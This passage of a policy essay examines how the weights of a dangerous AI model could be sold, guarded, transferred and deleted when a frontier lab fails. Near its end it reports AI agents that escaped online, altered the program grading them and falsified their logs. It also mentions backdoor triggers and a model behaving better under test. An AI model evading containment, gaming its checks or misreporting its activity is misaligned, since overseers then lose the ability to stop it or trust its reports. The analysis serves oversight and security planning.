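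Nonprofits have less reason to exploit the model, and evaluators such as METR understand the danger well. But nonprofits lack data centres, guards and usually money, although TTAM's purchase of 23andMe shows that one with a rich backer can win an auction. A nonprofit would be better suited to owning the model than to guarding it. It could decide who may use the model while a national laboratory kept the files, so that neither could misuse the model alone. However, the two organisations would have to agree quickly in an emergency.

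If the model will stay in storage, having a nonprofit own it and a government guard it looks best. If customers are to keep access, it would be hard to avoid involving a rival lab or a cloud company.

### Foreign buyers

A foreign company that wanted to buy an American lab would have to deal with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. CFIUS reviews deals that give a foreign person control of an American business, including deals that arise from a bankruptcy. It can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal. The full process can take about 105 days, a long time for a collapsing lab to hold a dangerous model. The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) invited ideas for speeding up reviews, including for foreign investors the committee already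 knows. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) cautions that the programme isn't final and shouldn't be described as changing CFIUS's jurisdiction.

CFIUS has jurisdiction over the purchase of a business, but model weights sold or licensed without any staff, customers or brand may not count as a business.

In late 2026 the US has no export control in force that was written for model weights, though one would be the obvious way to fill this gap. The Biden administration created such a control, classification 4E091, in its January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and removed most of it, including 4E091, on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

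The new regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre that will supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This may make it harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model abroad, but running one copy of a stolen or purchased model takes far fewer chips.

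The Commerce Department can still act case by case. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Spencer Fane identifies the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as one of these "is informed" letters. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also finds that the law fits the order poorly, partly because the department has said that potential access to technology doesn't count as releasing it. Selling weights to a foreign buyer would be a more ordinary export, since the buyer would receive the file.

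A bidder therefore has to ask whether it may hold a dangerous model, because it can't look this up, and the answer could be unpredictable. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, called the June letter "standardless". American bidders could be affected too, because the June order covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Under a similar order, an American holder might need a licence before some of its own engineers could access the model.

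An American buyer that wanted to relaunch the model might also go through the review of up to 30 days that President Trump set up by executive order on June 2, 2026. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but the Center for American Progress, a think tank, considers the system "voluntary" in name only.

### Can a rival lab hold a model without learning from it?

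Selling a dangerous model to a rival lab could damage competition more than selling First Republic to JPMorgan did, because the buyer would gain customers and also learn how to build better models. The training code, data and intermediate versions would show it what had worked and what hadn't. If the failed lab was ahead, the buyer could catch up in a weekend, including in the abilities that made the model dangerous.

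Competition law may not prevent a rival lab from buying the failed one. Regulators can accept a merger between competitors if one of them is failing, can't reorganise, and has looked in good faith for a buyer that would harm competition less. A lab with only three or four possible buyers could probably meet that test.

The usual reply is that a contract could bar a rival lab holding the model from using or studying it. The supervisor could easily enforce this for a stored model by encrypting the weights and keeping the key. But a national laboratory or a cloud company could store an encrypted file just as well, so there would be little reason to choose a rival lab.

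Rival labs are most useful when the model has to keep running, but the bar on exploiting it is then much harder to enforce. The holder's staff have to try jailbreaks on the model and read its answers to check whether the classifiers are working. An engineer who does this for a month will learn what the model is good at and may guess how the failed lab trained it. The holder could also train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, without copying the weights.

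An auditor could detect some of this if the holder put the model in a separate subsidiary, with its own staff and computers, and let the auditor record every request the staff sent. A million requests about advanced mathematics would be hard to explain as safety testing. If the auditor found distillation, the supervisor could demand that the holder delete the resulting model, much as the FTC made WW International delete models built on children's data. No similar safeguard would work for ideas, because an engineer could take a better understanding of training back to the parent company without copying any files. California, where many AI engineers work, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop people from changing jobs.

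So the ban could stop the holder from copying the model wholesale, but not from learning from it. The holder would keep its advantage until other labs caught up. It might be better for several labs to lend engineers to a neutral holder. The engineers would still take ideas back to their labs, but no single lab would get all the ideas or any of the weights.

### Why the highest bid can be the wrong one

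Suppose that two bidders pass the basic tests of fitness. Bidder A offers $3 billion for the model and has a 4% chance of letting someone steal it while it is the holder. Bidder B offers $2 billion and has a 1% chance. Creditors would prefer A. But if a theft would cost the public H billion dollars, the price minus the expected cost of theft is 3 − 0.04H for A and 2 − 0.01H for B. The two are equal when:

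0.03H = 1, so H ≈ 33

B is therefore the better choice if a theft would cost more than about $33 billion.

| Cost of a theft ($ billion) | A's price less expected harm ($ billion) | B's price less expected harm ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| 33 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 125 | −2.0 | 0.75 |
| 500 | −17.0 | −3.0 |

For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses an estimate of about $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina. If the damage would exceed $200 billion, the expected harm from accepting even B's bid is greater than the bid's value. The supervisor should then consider whether a safer holder could store the model or whether to delete it.

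An ordinary auction may even favour the more careless bidder. Auctions tend to go to whoever most overestimates the value of what is on sale, a problem known as the winner's curse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this idea to the race between labs, where the company that moves fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the risks. Likewise, a bidder who ignored the chance of a dangerous model being stolen would expect lower costs and could bid more.

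It is very hard to tell whether the expected harm from the theft of a real model would exceed the $33 billion threshold. Most thefts might do little harm, while one might do an enormous amount. Friedman cites an estimate that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. If a theft had one chance in 480 of leading to a pandemic that costly, the expected harm from this possibility alone would reach $33 billion. Nobody can say with confidence whether the true chance is one in 50 or one in 50,000. The estimate should also count only harm that would not have happened without the theft. If criminals could download an equally capable model six months later, the theft would have given them only a six-month head start.

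The chances of theft are almost as uncertain. If B's were 3% rather than 1%, the threshold would rise to $100 billion. A clean record would hardly help to tell the bidders apart, because A would avoid a theft 96% of the time and B 99% of the time. Break-in tests are more informative, but they don't measure how often real attackers would try.

A rule that chose the bidder with the least expected harm would need a new law, because it would have to count harm to the public, which the FDIC's least-cost test does not. An independent assessor would have to estimate the chance of the model being stolen from each bidder, using the same method for all of them, and estimate the harm using one fixed set of scenarios. The rule should also cover misuse by the holder's own customers, which may be more likely than theft.

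It would also have to deal with the creditors, who would lose $1 billion if B won. They might argue that the government had taken their property without compensation, or lend less to labs in future. The reply is that A could offer the extra billion only because it didn't have to pay for the risk it created.

Because the estimates would be rough, a two-stage rule might work better. The supervisor would first exclude every bidder above a maximum chance of theft, and the highest bidder among the rest would win. If the maximum were 2%, A would have to spend more on security before it could bid. The FDIC similarly approves bidders before an auction. The rule would ignore differences in risk below the limit, so a bidder just under it could beat a much safer one, but the supervisor would have to defend only one number in court.

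### Paying for a model that earns nothing

If the supervisor decides that nobody should run the model, the holder would earn nothing from it, but the costs of keeping it safe would continue. Suppose that guards, a secure building and a small team of experts cost $20 million a year. Keeping the model for three years would cost $60 million.

The supervisor would then have to run the auction in reverse and pay whichever bidder asked for the least. The lowest bidder may simply be planning to hire fewer guards, so the contract would have to specify the security in detail, and the supervisor could hold back part of each payment until an inspector had checked the security.

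The failed lab's assets are the natural first source of money. The lab may have chips, customer contracts and harmless models to sell, and a statute could require custody costs to be paid before ordinary creditors. This funding would fail if secured lenders have claims on everything valuable, or if the lab runs out of cash before it can sell anything.

Labs could avoid that problem by setting money aside while they are rich. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public in October 2026, and $60 million is less than 0.05% of that. The money would have to be held in a trust outside the company, as it is in many nuclear decommissioning funds, so that creditors couldn't claim it in bankruptcy. The main objection is that a regulator has to set the amount years ahead. If a lab trained a far more dangerous model than anyone had expected, the trust might hold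 too little, and a struggling lab couldn't add more.

A levy on all labs would share this risk. The FDIC charges riskier banks higher premiums, and a custody fund could do the same with labs, but it isn't obvious how to measure a lab's risk. A formula based on computing power would charge a careful lab as much as a careless one with the same computing power, so the fund would also need scores from security inspections. The fund would also have very few payers. When one of thousands of banks fails, each of the others pays little of the cost. If one of five labs failed, the fund would lose a fifth of its payers, and an AI crash could remove several at once.

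Trout warns that flat-rate levies create the worst moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when others bear the losses. Trout's example is the US oil spill fund, which gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel. Moral hazard matters more for a fund that compensates victims than for one that pays guards after a lab has failed, because owners who have lost their company gain little from having its model guarded.

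Taxpayers could pay from the first day, without waiting for a sale or a levy. But if labs expect the government to pay, they have less reason to set money aside. As a sensible compromise, the government could advance the money in the first weeks and recover it from the trust, the estate or the levy, in that order.

### Paying for a catastrophe

Guarding a model might cost tens of millions of dollars, but a theft could cause damage a thousand times larger. Trout asked which AI companies couldn't pay if they owed $20 billion, chosen because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, while smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, because they had little cash to spare but might be able to raise more.

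These findings are based on finances from early 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year. Anthropic now has $131 billion on hand and could pay $20 billion several times over, but a lab that collapses after running out of money can't pay even a small claim. The damage could also exceed $20 billion. Anthropic's cash would barely cover a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina, and no company could pay for one as costly as Covid-19.

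Insurance would help with smaller losses. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expects insurers to charge 6–10% of the maximum payout each year for a few hundred million dollars of cover. Cover of $300 million would then cost $18–30 million a year, about as much as the guards in the earlier example. Insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million. Existing policies also tend to exclude failures of critical infrastructure, which a stolen hacking model could cause.

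The insurance market has since become more difficult. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government interventions to build a stronger market. The chief executive of Marsh, a large insurance broker, warned that broad AI exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

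Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. It also warned that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic's insurance hadn't fully covered a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

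Trout would require the leading labs to carry at least about $2 billion of insurance against specific catastrophes. The labs could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, and if they didn't, the government would force insurers to create a shared pool. American nuclear plant operators own a mutual that uses safety inspections to set its premiums. An AI mutual could inspect labs' security for years before one failed, and its records would help a supervisor compare bidders. However, the mutual would be owned by the same few labs that were bidding. The insurance would also have to continue after a bankrupt lab stopped paying premiums.

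A government could instead offer the holder a shared-loss agreement that applies only if the holder has kept to its contract. This might attract bidders who would otherwise stay away, but taxpayers could face an unlimited bill.

Under Friedman's proposal for shared residual liability, if a frontier lab caused a catastrophe and couldn't cover the damages, the other frontier labs would have to pay the rest. Each lab's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue, much as the FDIC calculates banks' premiums. For example, if the damages were $100 billion, the responsible lab could pay $40 billion, and three other labs had risk scores of 50, 30 and 20, those three would pay $30 billion, $18 billion and $12 billion respectively.

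Friedman wants to give labs a reason to watch one another, but the scheme could also help with custody. Labs that could still owe $60 billion because of a failed rival's model would have a good reason to spend $20 million a year guarding it. The law would have to make clear that they remained liable after the model changed hands, which Friedman's article doesn't discuss.

Trout doubts that the threat of having to pay later is enough to make labs regulate themselves. In 1975 Congress made American nuclear operators share the cost of any major accident at another operator's plant, but the operators regulated themselves effectively only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Moral hazard is another concern, since a lab might take more risks if its rivals would pay for part of the damage. Friedman's main answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible lab has spent everything it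 has.

Friedman warns, however, that if a lab has to go bankrupt before anyone helps, it might lose its staff and important assets to less scrupulous owners, including foreign competitors. The proposal therefore allows exceptions in which the other labs pay earlier and the rescued lab repays them over time. The failing lab could then keep its model, its guards and the people who understand the model and its security, but the other labs would have to lend money to a competitor.

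## How could the weights be inspected and handed over without spreading them?

The FDIC keeps a bank sale quiet for a few weeks because news of it could start a run. Once the bank reopens under its new owner, that reason no longer applies, and the FDIC publishes the buyer's name and most of the terms. With a dangerous model, the public could safely learn on the first day that the lab had failed and was looking for a new holder for the model, but the weights, the plans for guarding them and some of the lab's research would have to stay secret long after the sale.

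A lab's research can be as dangerous as its weights. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) said that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose. They have restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

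If either company had gone bankrupt that week, its estate would have owned a way to attack other people's encryption. A spy agency might pay a lot for that, and managers with a duty to creditors would find the offer hard to ignore. Even a well-meant sale would be risky, because bidders routinely ask what a company has discovered, when and with which tools. A court could exclude the findings from the sale and leave them with the government, but the model that found the weaknesses could probably find them again. The buyer would also have to maintain the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening to stop their models from helping with such attacks.

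Findings like these don't have to stay secret forever. The newer US encryption standards don't share the weaknesses, so publishing the methods will do much less harm once most systems have switched, although old recorded messages could still be at risk. Other labs may also make the same discoveries. A confidentiality agreement for a lab's sale should therefore end when an event, such as the completion of that switch, makes the information harmless, rather than after a fixed two or three years.

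### What should bidders be allowed to see?

A bidder for a failed bank can read most of what it is buying in the FDIC's data room. If five companies bid for a lab, each with its own engineers, bankers and lawyers, more than a hundred people might read the same files. The receiver would have to release information in stages, to fewer people each time.

Every approved bidder needs to understand the business, so it could see the revenue from each product, the customer contracts, the schedule of safety obligations, staff numbers, published test scores, how many chips the model needs and how many sets of weights there are. It shouldn't learn where the copies are, who has access to them or what the lab's tests of dangerous abilities found, since those details would help someone plan a theft.

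Only one or two finalists that had already passed the ownership checks and break-in tests should be allowed to try the model, and only on the lab's own machines. First, a neutral evaluator would compute the hash of the weights file and compare it with the inventory, so that the estate couldn't demonstrate a better model than the one it was selling. The lab's staff would then load the file onto computers with no outside connection. The finalist's engineers would question the model from a room at the lab, with the classifiers switched on, and leave with scores instead of the model's answers. They could also interview the security staff and see which software the model depends on.

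Even test access can leak a model's abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six China-based AI firms used large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from American models, including Claude and GPT. A finalist needs far fewer answers to evaluate a model. If the model gets about half of the test questions right, 1,000 questions are enough to measure its success rate to within about three percentage points, with 95% confidence. A few thousand would let the finalist compare several skills with those of rival models. But even a thousand good answers can help train another model, so the answers should stay in the inspection room.

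The neutral evaluator would be the only outsider to test the model with its filters off. It would also see the security audits, the list of unfixed flaws in other people's software and any findings the court had excluded from the sale. It could then tell a finalist, for example, that the model had crossed the lab's threshold for help with biological weapons, without showing what the model had written.

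Some labs already let outsiders work this way. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess its models from a secure environment on its premises. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Assessors who were already inside when a lab failed could start work the same day. However, the lab's estate could drop their contracts, so the supervisor would need the right to keep them on and the money to pay them. The supervisor should also add a new assessor, because one who had approved the lab's security might be slow to notice that it was bad.

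A finalist would still have to take some things on trust. Someone may have trained the model to misbehave when it meets a particular phrase, and no number of ordinary tests can rule that out. The model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Above all, nobody can show the finalist that the weights are still secret. Jeffrey used to work on security at Anthropic and now leads Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI. He said in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that victims never detect most attacks by states.

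The contract could share this risk by delaying part of the payment. On a price of $2 billion, the buyer might pay $1.7 billion at once and put $300 million in an escrow account for a year. If evidence emerged that someone had stolen the weights before the sale, the buyer would get the $300 million back. The creditors would wait longer for some of their money, but they would probably get a better price than from a bidder who had to assume the weights were already stolen. The buyer would have an incentive to blame its own leaks on the failed lab, so both sides would need reliable logs from before the handover.

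### How much could a bankruptcy court keep secret?

Creditors want to check that the lab got a good price for its model, and the public has an interest in knowing who will hold it. Section 107 of the Bankruptcy Code serves both interests by making papers filed in a bankruptcy case public unless an exception applies.

The exceptions are fairly broad. If the lab or another party asks, the court has to protect trade secrets and confidential research, development or commercial information. In 1994 a federal appeals court in New York kept a licensing deal between the film company Orion and McDonald's under seal, holding that commercial information doesn't have to be a trade secret to qualify. The weights and the plans for guarding them should qualify easily. A judge can also withhold information if disclosing it would put someone at undue risk of unlawful injury, which could cover the names of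 the few people holding the encryption keys. Bankruptcy Rule 9018 also covers government matters that a statute or regulation makes confidential.

None of these exceptions covers information just because it is dangerous. The results of a biological weapons test would probably count as confidential research, but the lab's lawyers would have to argue that. They might make the same argument for facts that are merely embarrassing. If the lab had lost track of a copy the year before, it would surely want to seal the report. The judge should refuse to keep the loss itself secret, since it affects the model's value and the danger to the public. The identities of the bidders and their backers should also be public.

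A judge could let a few people read the sealed papers on behalf of everyone else. In large cases, a committee represents the unsecured creditors. Its lawyers and a technical adviser with a security clearance could read the papers and tell the members whether the restrictions on bidders had lowered the price unreasonably, without revealing the details. The public version would include the price, the buyer's owners, the safety obligations and the evaluator's overall conclusion.

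The most dangerous material should never enter the court's files. Sealing a document restricts who may read it, but the document is still on a computer that hackers can attack. In August 2025 the federal courts acknowledged sophisticated and persistent attacks on their case management system. Since 2021 they have let lawyers file highly sensitive documents on paper or on a secure device. Even that seems unnecessary for a list of unfixed software flaws, since the judge could read it in a secure room at the lab and leave it there.

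### How secure would the new site have to be?

In 2024, RAND, a US research institute, published a five-level scale for how well a lab protects its weights. Each level should stop a more capable kind of attacker. In the table below, the second column follows Jeffrey's explanation, and the third gives suggestions for what a new site at each level could reasonably hold.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What a site at this level could hold |
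|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals making random attacks | No dangerous model |
| 2 | Opportunistic criminals who use ransomware or phishing | Old models that endanger nobody |
| 3 | Well-resourced groups without state backing | A model that no state is likely to want, or a more dangerous one for a few days in an emergency |
| 4 | States making a moderate effort | A restricted model for a limited period |
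| 5 | The most capable states when the model is a top priority | The most dangerous models |

The leading labs are still around the middle of this scale. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3, which means they can keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3. These are second-hand accounts of the same security reviews, which may explain the small disagreement. In early 2024, Jeffrey guessed that most labs were between levels 2 and 3. If that was right, their security has improved very little since, while their models have become much more attractive to steal.

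Requiring a new site to be as secure as the failed lab therefore wouldn't be enough, but requiring level 5 might exclude every bidder. Jeffrey cited RAND as suggesting that the research needed for level 5 could take as long as five years, and guessed that full protection would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. A site that only stores the weights could get much closer to level 5, because it can cut every network connection and needs very few staff. If a foreign state is likely to want the model and no bidder can run it at level 4 or above, the supervisor should probably have the model stored until one can.

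*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility, not a private business decision. The argument is stronger for a failed lab, because a buyer may need months to build defences that a government already has.

The handover would give attackers new ways to reach the weights. Jeffrey describes how Chinese hackers stole designs for the F-35 fighter by first attacking some of its less secure contractors. A transfer would bring lawyers, couriers, auditors and a second host into contact with the lab's systems. Jeffrey also says the hacking group Lapsus$ first got into the chip company Nvidia by tricking people, without any advanced tools. A collapsed lab would be an easy target for this because many strangers would have legitimate reasons to ask for access. The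 receiver should grant access only in person, with two people present who already know the applicant.

### Copying the weights to a new site

If the buyer wants to run the model in its own data centre, an outsider would first check the lab's inventory of weights against the cloud host's storage records, where forgotten backups should show up as very large files. The buyer may need only the current version, and leaving the other sets of weights behind would mean fewer to protect during the transfer.

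The receiver then freezes access. Training stops, nobody can download anything, and only a few named people working in pairs can access the files. Customers can keep using the model because the servers already have it loaded. The evaluator computes a hash for each file, both sides sign the list of hashes, and the access logs go onto storage that nobody can overwrite. If the weights turn up online a year later, those logs may show whether the lab or the buyer lost them.

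A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. To protect the files in transit, the new holder would create a pair of encryption keys in a tamper-resistant device at its own site. It would send the lab the public key, which can only lock the files, and keep the private key that unlocks them, so the lab's staff could not open the copy they sent.

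This protection is only as strong as the encryption, because someone who copied the locked drive could store it for years and wait for a way to break in. Anthropic and OpenAI haven't said which cryptography is weak, so the safest choice is the newer US standards. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, and critical systems sooner. If a lab collapsed before finishing, the receiver would have to find out which of the lab's systems still used the old methods.

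When the drive arrives, the new holder computes the hashes again. A match shows that the files are intact, but the safeguards must be tested separately. Evaluators would try known jailbreaks on the classifiers, set off false alarms to see who responded, and order the model to stop. They would also give the model the same test questions at both sites. The answers may differ slightly because the sites use different chips, so the evaluators would compare scores rather than exact wording.

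The old site has to keep its copy of the weights until the new site passes its tests, in case the old site needs to resume the service. The period when both sites hold the weights is therefore the riskiest part of the move. If each site had a 1% chance per month of losing the weights to a thief, keeping them at both for a month would raise the chance to about 2%. The contract should limit this overlap, perhaps to two weeks. After that, the old site would delete its copy, unless the new site had failed its tests, in which case the new site would delete its copy instead.

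### Leaving the weights where they are

The alternative is to leave the files on the same machines and change who controls them, much as a failed bank's branches reopen under a new owner with the same vaults. The inventory then has to list the files and every account, password, software key and supplier that can reach the weights, because that access will continue after the sale unless someone revokes it. The receiver would suspend all access and restore only what somebody could justify. The evaluator would compute the hashes and save the logs as before.

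Companies often encrypt a large file with one key and then encrypt that key with a master key. If the new holder changed only the master key, which takes seconds, an engineer who had kept the file's own key could still unlock the weights. The new holder should instead encrypt the weights again with new keys and check that it can open them before destroying the old keys. Destroying the old keys too early could lock it out of a model it had just bought for billions.

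Giving one person the new master key would also be unwise. Secret sharing can split a key into five parts so that any three rebuild it, while two reveal nothing. The new holder and the supervisor could have two parts each and the cloud host one. Any two of these organisations could then recover the key in an emergency, but none could do it alone.

At an agreed hour, the hosting contract would pass to the new holder, and the staff would start working for it, perhaps at the same desks. Many of the acceptance tests would check that old access no longer worked. For example, a former executive would try to log in and should fail. The evaluators would also check that alarms reached the new duty staff and that the model stopped when ordered to. If something went wrong, the receiver could restore the previous settings from a saved record, without a second copy of the weights at another site.

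Weights that stay in place are also easier to watch. A thief could copy 2 terabytes in less than three minutes over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If the host limited all outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than 18 days. That limit would still allow roughly 200,000 words of text a second, which is plenty for a small group of approved users but not enough for a mass-market chatbot.

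If the weights stay where they are, an intruder already in the lab's systems could still be there after the sale. Moving them to clean machines would be better if the lab had suffered a serious break-in, if its data centre was about to close, or if the host was a creditor whom the supervisor didn't trust. In most other cases, it seems best to transfer control first and leave the files in place. The new holder can move them months later, when the staff have settled in and are no longer working through the weekend.

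### Can anyone prove that the old copies are gone?

Neither procedure covers unlisted copies, which is the biggest difference from selling a bank's loans. When a bank sells a loan, the borrower gets notice to pay the new owner, so an old copy of the loan file is worthless, but an old copy of the weights works as well as the new one. A licensee may have a copy, as Disney might under its deal with Character.AI, and so may the cloud host and former staff.

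Even known copies can take a long time to disappear. Google's cloud service allows about six months for deleted customer data to expire from its backups. Destroying an encryption key is faster, because it makes every copy locked with that key unreadable, including forgotten backups. But it doesn't affect unlocked copies, and someone has to unlock the weights to run the model.

The receiver could collect three kinds of evidence. The most technical is attestation, in which a chip produces a signed record of the software running on its machine. If nobody has tampered with the chip, this record can show that a particular server ran the approved deletion program, but it provides no evidence about other servers.

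Auditors could look for copies missing from the inventory by searching the logs for large transfers and checking the host's storage bills, since someone paying to store an extra 2 terabytes may have an extra copy. They could also search disks for files whose hashes match those of the weights, but altering a single number in a file changes its hash completely, so this finds only exact copies. Logs may have gaps, and they won't record a drive that someone carried out of the building.

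Sworn statements can cover places that auditors can't search, such as engineers' homes. Lying in one is a crime, and having to sign one may prompt a careless person to look through old drives. But people can't swear to the deletion of a copy they don't know about, and someone who has already sold the weights to a foreign government will probably sign a false statement anyway.

All this evidence gets weaker as the number of copies grows. Suppose a lab had 40 copies to delete, and each deletion had an independent 99% chance of being complete. The chance that at least one copy survived would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. With five copies, it would be only about 5%. Keeping few copies while the lab is healthy will therefore help a future transfer more than collecting deletion certificates afterwards.

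Labs could also make leaks easier to trace by giving each authorised holder a version with its own pattern of changes to the weights, too small to affect how the model behaves. The pattern in a leaked file would then show who had lost it. A skilled thief could blur the pattern with further training, but many leaks come from careless people rather than skilled ones. The contract shouldn't promise that the buyer has the only copy, because nobody can know that.

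### Keeping the safeguards running

A dangerous model needs much more protection while it is running than while it is stored as a locked file. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's defences at each stage from training to public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes three nested barriers. Sandboxes limit what the model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out, and it monitors everything its frontier models produce.

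A buyer that had copied the weights would have to rebuild all of this before running the model once. If the weights stayed in place, the barriers would remain, but only as long as someone maintained them. A receiver looking for savings might easily cut the continual testing, because it uses expensive computing power.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops automatically if the system itself breaks down. This would help if a lab collapsed, because an unattended model would stop producing output instead of running unsupervised. But the system works only on machines connected to it, so it couldn't stop a stolen copy.

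Somebody also has to decide whether to stop the model. OpenAI halts a flagged process if its staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September 2026, however, it took 2.5 hours to stop an agent that had got online (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). The monitors had detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person had started checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, so most of the delay came after a human was involved. OpenAI had plenty of money and staff then. During a bankruptcy, the person on duty might have just resigned, or might not know who was still allowed to stop a model.

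The receiver would therefore have to pay the security staff to stay. Paying 30 people $500,000 each to stay for six months would cost $15 million, less than 1% of a $2 billion sale. They could get half when the new holder took over and half 90 days later, once the safeguards had passed another test. Confidentiality agreements should also bar all bidders from recruiting these people before the sale, although other companies could still recruit them.

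Bankruptcy law makes such payments hardest for executives. Under section 503(c), an estate can pay an executive to stay only if that person has a genuine job offer at the same pay or better and is essential to the survival of the business. It also caps the amount. Congress reasonably wanted to stop managers from rewarding themselves while creditors lost money. But a head of security may count as an executive, and a lab that is closing cannot show that anyone is essential to its survival. Ordinary engineers are easier to pay, since the judge only has to find that the circumstances justify it. An exception for people who guard a dangerous model would be a small change to the law.

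The machines need a similar guarantee, so the supervisor could pay the cloud host 90 days in advance in return for a promise not to cut off the monitors, delete the logs or move the weights. Someone also has to keep paying for services such as web domains and email. In January 2025 the security researcher Dylan Ayrey showed that anyone who bought a failed start-up's lapsed domain could recreate its staff's email addresses and use them to log in to some of its old accounts, including Slack and Zoom. A domain costs a few dollars a year, so the receiver should keep renewing the lab's domains long after the model has gone to its new holder.

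## Who could order the transfer, when, and what if no buyer is fit?

Only a regulator can end a bank's charter and hand the bank to the FDIC, so a bank's managers don't decide when it closes. *Too Scared to Use* (Zhang, 2026) contrasts banks with ordinary companies, which usually file for bankruptcy themselves and are rarely forced into it by creditors. No US agency appears to have similar power to close an AI lab, so the lab's managers would normally choose when to file, and they have the most reason to delay.

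Bank regulators can also act before a bank becomes insolvent. A bank with assets of $10 billion and debts of $9.8 billion could still pay everyone on paper, but its equity has fallen to 2% of its assets, the limit at which the authorities generally have to close it. Before that, a bank has to file a plan to rebuild its capital when its equity falls below about 4%, and regulators can make it replace its managers or sell itself below about 3%. These limits restrain regulators as well as banks. Congress set up the system in 1991, after regulators had let many insolvent savings institutions stay open in the hope that they would recover.

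### What could trigger a takeover of a lab?

The easiest trigger to calculate would be the number of months before a lab runs out of cash. A lab that has $12 billion and spends $1 billion a month more than it earns has a year left. A trigger at six months would leave time to prepare a sale, even one that needed a 105-day foreign investment review. But young companies often get down to a few months of cash before they raise more, so the trigger would apply to some labs that were about to recover. It could also cause a collapse, because investors might avoid a lab that was close to the limit.

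A lab could also game a cash trigger by paying suppliers late or borrowing just before the reporting date. New Consensus' *The Won't Get Fooled Again Act*, a plan for dealing with failed banks and AI companies, describes how cloud companies often invest in AI start-ups on the condition that the start-ups spend the money on the investors' cloud services. That money counts as cash, but the start-ups can't use it to pay guards. Cash can also run out too slowly to be a useful warning. Character.AI lost most of its staff while it still had plenty of money in the bank.

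So it might be better for a supervisor to step in when too many security staff leave, such as a third of them within 30 days. But an ordinary reorganisation could trigger this, and the lab could avoid it by giving other engineers security titles. If a rival hired the whole team at once, the supervisor could step in only after the lab had lost them. An unannounced drill would be harder to fake. An inspector could turn up one night, ask whoever was on duty to stop a model, and time them. Unlike a headcount, a drill might have revealed that OpenAI would take hours to stop its escaped agent in September.

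Failed containment is a trigger more directly related to the danger, but staff may not recognise it. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The agents had also altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A model could therefore manipulate this trigger without the lab's help.

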